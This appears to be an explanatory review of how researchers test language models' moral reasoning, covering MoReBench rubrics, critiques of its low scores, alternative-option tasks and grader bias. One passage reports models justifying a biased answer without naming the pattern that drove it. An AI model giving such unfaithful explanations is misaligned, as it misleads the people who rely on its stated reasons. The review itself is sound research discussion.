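The new results don't necessarily contradict the 2025 experiment. The researchers selected the MORPH-1K dilemmas for language strongly associated with moral concerns, and the distractions left most of that language in place, whereas in 2025 they had tried to remove it. A model can find words like "betray" in a text full of distractions even if it can't recognize a betrayal described without such words.

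### Scoring the reasoning itself

A researcher can ask for the reasoning and grade it directly instead of inferring it from the answers. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, such as whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration, explains a trade-off or avoids harmful advice. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential).

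Suppose the moving story had these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | One response |
|---|---|---|
| notes that the father could die | +3 | met |
| notes that the friend is relying on the promise | +2 | not met |
| suggests calling an ambulance | +1 | met |
| advises ignoring the symptoms | −3 | avoided |

The response earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 available points, or 78%. An empty response would earn 33%, because it gives no harmful advice.

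The researchers scored the thinking text that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the text satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those for integrating conflicting considerations logically. Part of that gap may exist because avoiding saying something harmful is easier than making a specific point.

A big advantage of the benchmark over tests of verdicts is that its criteria don't seem to reward a particular verdict. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of reasoning scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

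The effect of length is harder to correct for. Longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer, possibly because they wrote out more of their steps. The researchers therefore also report a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. This correction is severe. If one model scores 60% with 2,000 characters and another scores 35% with 1,000, their corrected scores are 30% and 35%, so the model that covered far more of what matters ranks second.

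Chiu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning can't predict moral reasoning, since none of the correlations was above 0.22. But with only 14 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could easily have been too small to detect a substantial relationship.

### The case against the low scores

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* made models look worse than they are. Experts wrote lists of what a good analysis should cover, but the models wrote their analyses without seeing the lists. A sensible analysis doesn't mention everything that could matter, so leaving a point out doesn't prove that the writer would have missed it.

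They therefore asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. For 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, by weight. The same models' ordinary answers had earned 68.2% to 71.9%.

This is good evidence that the models know more than they include in an answer, but the test may be lenient. The list from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, contained 86.2% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's list did. Long, general lists may cover most points in almost any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar could check this by comparing the experts' criteria with lists that models had written for a different dilemma.

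Their second argument is that models find considerations the experts missed. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the experts had made. But 2,559 of the models' extra points and 542 of the experts' were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Without this category, the ratio of model-only to expert-only points falls from 2.3 to 1.6. For consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were about equal, at 878 for the models and 917 for the experts.

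Their last argument is about how the experts' criteria are worded. Some combine several demands, although the instructions called for one per criterion. When an expert's criterion and a model's criterion made roughly the same point, the same answers met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the experts' criteria as too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards. After models rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

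More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were almost certain to rise, whether the rewriting made the test fairer or just easier. *MoReBench* includes deliberately poor reasoning that experts also wrote for 30 dilemmas, which could be used to check. If the poor reasoning gains as much from the new criteria as the good reasoning does, the test has become easier. The scores of the 13 models did move closer together, and the small Gemma 3 4B now scores 89.0%, less than a percentage point below GPT-5.4.

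Zhu and Lazar also say that without human analyses for comparison, nobody can tell whether 60% is a poor score. The experts' high-quality reasoning in *MoReBench*, which scored 0.53 and 0.55, provides a rough comparison. If those scores are on the same scale from 0 to 1, they suggest that 60% is quite respectable, although the experts wrote only about 500 words per dilemma.

The paper seriously weakens the claim that models reason badly about morality. It is less convincing as evidence that they reason well, because listing considerations is only part of reasoning. Someone can list "the father could die" and "she made a promise" and still not know which matters more. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria tests knowledge, while an open answer also tests the ability to organise that knowledge.

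### Coming up with another option

A respondent can also show reasoning by proposing an option the story doesn't offer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* asked people and models to write two new options for each of 164 dilemmas: a compromise, and one that reframed the conflict, for example by involving someone new. In the moving story, the woman could carry boxes for an hour, or ask a neighbour who is a nurse to check on her father right away.

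In head-to-head comparisons, compromises written by people won 29.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5 and 57.2% each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Two expert evaluators, who scored the options against checklists, also generally preferred the models' work. The models' advantage was less consistent on feasibility. For the reframed options, GPT-5 won 43.8% of the feasibility comparisons and people won 43.0%.

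Proposing a good new option is better evidence of reasoning than choosing a good one from a menu, because the respondent can't do it by guessing. But the option could still come from memory, since nearly half of the 164 dilemmas were based on film plots and a model trained on text about a film may reproduce the characters' solution. The researchers also compared the proposals only as written, so they didn't test practical assumptions such as the neighbour being at home.

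### Stated reasons and actual reasons

People don't always know why they reached a verdict. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many called it wrong and mentioned dangers that the story ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, some admitted they couldn't explain their verdict but refused to change it. Haidt and colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*. In their interpretation, the students first reached a verdict by intuition and then tried to defend it with reasons.

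Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that many participants didn't believe the incest would be harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone who still expects harm has a reason for the verdict, even if the interviewer won't accept it. People may also hold, as a moral principle, that incest is simply wrong. Dumbfounding may therefore show that people struggle to defend their reasons to an interviewer, more than that they have none.

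In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found that people judged harm worse when it was the means to an end than when it was a side effect, but many whose verdicts followed this principle couldn't state it. Participants could much more easily explain why they judged harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. A researcher who scored only the explanations would have missed a factor that affected the verdicts.

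Language models' explanations can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and then justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Most of the questions weren't about morality, but the problem is no less likely with moral questions.

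*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) studied moral explanations one step at a time. Three models reasoned in four steps, and for each step another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step relied on them. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps. These changes don't necessarily mean the reasoning was erratic. The leading theory often had only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch, and weighing duties against consequences normally involves considering both.

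They also tested whether using only one theory would help. Six models reached 60.8% accuracy on benchmark questions when they reasoned in steps and could use any theory, but only 53.4% when they had to use one. The written reasoning may therefore affect the answer. However, the 53.4% figure is an average over all five theories, some of which may have suited a question badly, and the instruction to use one theory could have changed the answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

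A set of vignettes can help check whether a rating depended on the reason given for it. Suppose Clara gives a 9 and explains that the woman may leave because her father could die. If she also gives a 9 when he has a cold, her rating didn't depend on the danger to his life, or at least something else was enough to produce it. A researcher can also edit a model's written reasoning before it gives its final answer, replacing "he could die" with "he will be fine by tomorrow". If the verdict stays the same after many such edits, it probably didn't depend on that step.

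### Graders who prefer good writing

Even a faithful explanation has to be graded fairly. *MoReBench* used a model to grade, and the model's agreement with human graders was about 76 out of 100 in the category where it did worst. Kilov and colleagues list several known biases of model graders, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. They also object that a grader has to be able to recognise what matters morally, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

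*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* has a striking example of what could be a preference for model-written text. People and 15 models chose between the two original courses of action and two new ones. The table shows how often they picked one of the new options:

| Respondents | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
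| 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the dilemmas could explain some of the gap. But people read the same dilemmas and chose the new options about equally often in both sets. The models may have been responding to a style of writing that people hardly noticed or didn't care about. If so, a model that grades moral reasoning could mistakenly reward style too.

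Writing style can also sway human graders. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the way people and models write may have influenced their assessors, and suggest having a model rewrite the human answers, or people rewrite the models' answers, so that all the answers read alike.

Before trusting graders, a researcher can test them by mixing a few specially written answers in with the real ones. One could be a polished, well-organised analysis of the moving story that never mentions the father's chest pain, and another could be a clumsy paragraph of the same length that does. If a grader scores the polished answer higher, it is grading the quality of the prose.
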